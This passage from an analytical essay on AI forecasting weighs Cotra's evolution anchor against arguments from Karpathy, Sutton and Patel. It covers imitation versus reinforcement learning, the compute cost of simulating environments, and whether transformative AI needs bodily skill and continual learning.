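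Pope was arguing that AI need not make a sudden leap as humans did, but his point also weakens the second and fifth premises. Text records engineering, law and science well. If these were mainly responsible for transforming human life, a model may need less of what evolution produced than evolution's share of the history suggests.

However, culture needs learners who can absorb it, and evolution had to produce them. A chimpanzee could not learn engineering from a library. Many other animals learn from their parents without accumulating knowledge as people do, so the ability to pass on lessons can't fully explain human culture. Karpathy objected to Patel that language models had no culture of their own, and in October 2025 he knew of nothing like a model writing a book for other models to read and build on. Developers do train models on text that other models have written, but the developers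 choose that text, so this is closer to teaching than to a society developing its own ideas.

### Is imitation the right place to start?

Karpathy regards pretraining, which he calls "crappy evolution", as a practical starting point for reinforcement learning, not a way to make an animal. He calls today's models ghosts because they are entirely digital and mimic people, and he thinks developers should make them somewhat more like animals over time.

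Sutton thinks developers are wrong to start by having models imitate people. When Patel suggested in *Richard Sutton* that imitation gives a model a good basis for learning from experience, Sutton replied that a model can't have prior knowledge without some way to find out what is true. A person who expects a cup to break and sees it bounce learns something about cups, while a language model learns what a person would say about the cup and, in ordinary use, gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. Sutton also argued that predicting the next word isn't a real goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world.

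Richard Sutton wants a system that learns throughout its life by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting its behaviour to get more reward. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "a small veneer on the surface". He also expects a pattern he described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* to recur, in which methods that build in human knowledge do well at first and then lose to methods that make better use of growing computation. For example, the Go program AlphaGo began by imitating expert players, and its successor beat it after learning only from games against itself.

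Patel replied that reinforcement learning had given language models the goal of solving mathematics problems, and they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic. A hunter must know how to make the bait, where to find the seal and how to prepare the meat safely, and young people learn this by copying their elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but regarded such imitation as a small addition to trial and error. He thought mathematics was a special case because a system can calculate the consequences of assumptions, but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

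Sutton's criticism applies better to pretraining than to what follows it. Reinforcement learning does give a model feedback on whether it succeeded, and Karpathy's web agents show why it helps to imitate first. Go is an unusually favourable example for Sutton because its rules are fully known and a computer can play millions of games. But he is right that a model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, even when it encounters something surprising.

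The fourth premise is a bigger problem for Sutton's own approach than for imitation. As Karpathy pointed out, a squirrel doesn't learn everything from scratch, because evolution has prepared it. A network that starts from random parameters and learns only from experience has neither that preparation nor human text. It would need either a much better way of learning or a search, taking a lot of computation, for what the squirrel was born with. Sutton thinks animals learn by a few basic processes of prediction and trial and error. If he is right, researchers might be able to program those processes directly, without the search.

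### Who pays for the environment?

Sempere objects that the evolution anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, and Ahuja and Schmidt estimate how much this would add. The hardware for one game of Minecraft performs at most 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, so running it over the whole of evolution would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible compared with the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

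But 10^21 worms could hardly share a single game. If each had its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, 50 million times Cotra's estimate for the brains. A blogger estimated 10^60 FLOP for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, and Ahuja and Schmidt think his allowance of one FLOP per second for each atom was far too low. The estimates vary so widely because nobody knows how detailed a simulation must be for intelligence to evolve, or how many animals could share each part of it.

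Text supplies part of this environment with very little computation, because people have already written down some of what happened in the real world and a computer only has to read it. A model that predicts a diary entry about a frozen pipe learns something about cold weather without anyone having to simulate the ice. Text also records how people respond to one another, which would be especially hard to simulate because each person is as complex as the learner.

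Text can't react to what the model does. If a diarist thawed a frozen pipe with a hairdryer, the diary won't show what would have happened with a blowtorch. Another document may describe that, and a language model can simulate the pipe, but the simulation will be wrong wherever the model's knowledge is wrong. A learner that needs to try things out requires a real or simulated environment. Text therefore saves the least work on the abilities it leaves out, such as handling wet plates, which nobody can learn in a simulation built only from descriptions.

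Developers can also let a system learn in the real world, which requires no simulation but can't be sped up. Sutton favours this approach and, according to Sequoia Capital, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. For programming and mathematics, the problem nearly disappears because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof exactly and with little computation.

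### Does transformative AI need the missing abilities?

Ahuja and Schmidt note that Cotra's definition of transformative AI covers only software. Software has no body, so the definition makes the fifth premise harder to defend for bodily skill. In 2020 Cotra thought that networks trained only on tasks with quick results could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of economically valuable work. Her examples included customer service, routine programming and looking up research papers. That would fall short of another Industrial Revolution, but software that could do scientific research or run companies could have a much larger effect.

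Patel thinks AI that can fully replace a person at a computer would be like adding billions of skilled people to an economy that is short of them, and he can imagine economic growth of 20 per cent a year. Karpathy expects growth to stay at about 2 per cent. He said computers have been taking over work for decades without any visible jump in the growth figures, and he thinks AI will spread through the economy just as gradually. They disagree about economics as much as about AI, so a list of what models can do won't settle their disagreement.

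Software without bodily skill could rely on people for physical work, for example by designing a drug and leaving the laboratory work to technicians. This would slow it down, since experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow. The trial with beginners in a laboratory suggests that written instructions are a poor way to guide unskilled people, but skilled technicians already exist. Software that was good at research might also help to build better robots, in which case transformative AI would lead to dexterity rather than require it.

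Human drives are probably unnecessary too, as long as developers can specify what they want. The ability to learn is harder to do without. In 2025, Karpathy told Patel that nobody would hire an AI agent as an intern, partly because you couldn't tell it something and expect it to remember. Notes and longer prompts have since helped, but much of the most valuable work involves situations that no training data covers.

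Developers can make up for a model's slow learning if they have enough examples. A model that needs a million solved problems to master a branch of mathematics can generate them and check its own answers. It can't do that with clinical trials, which take years and involve real patients, so a medical researcher has to learn a lot from each one.
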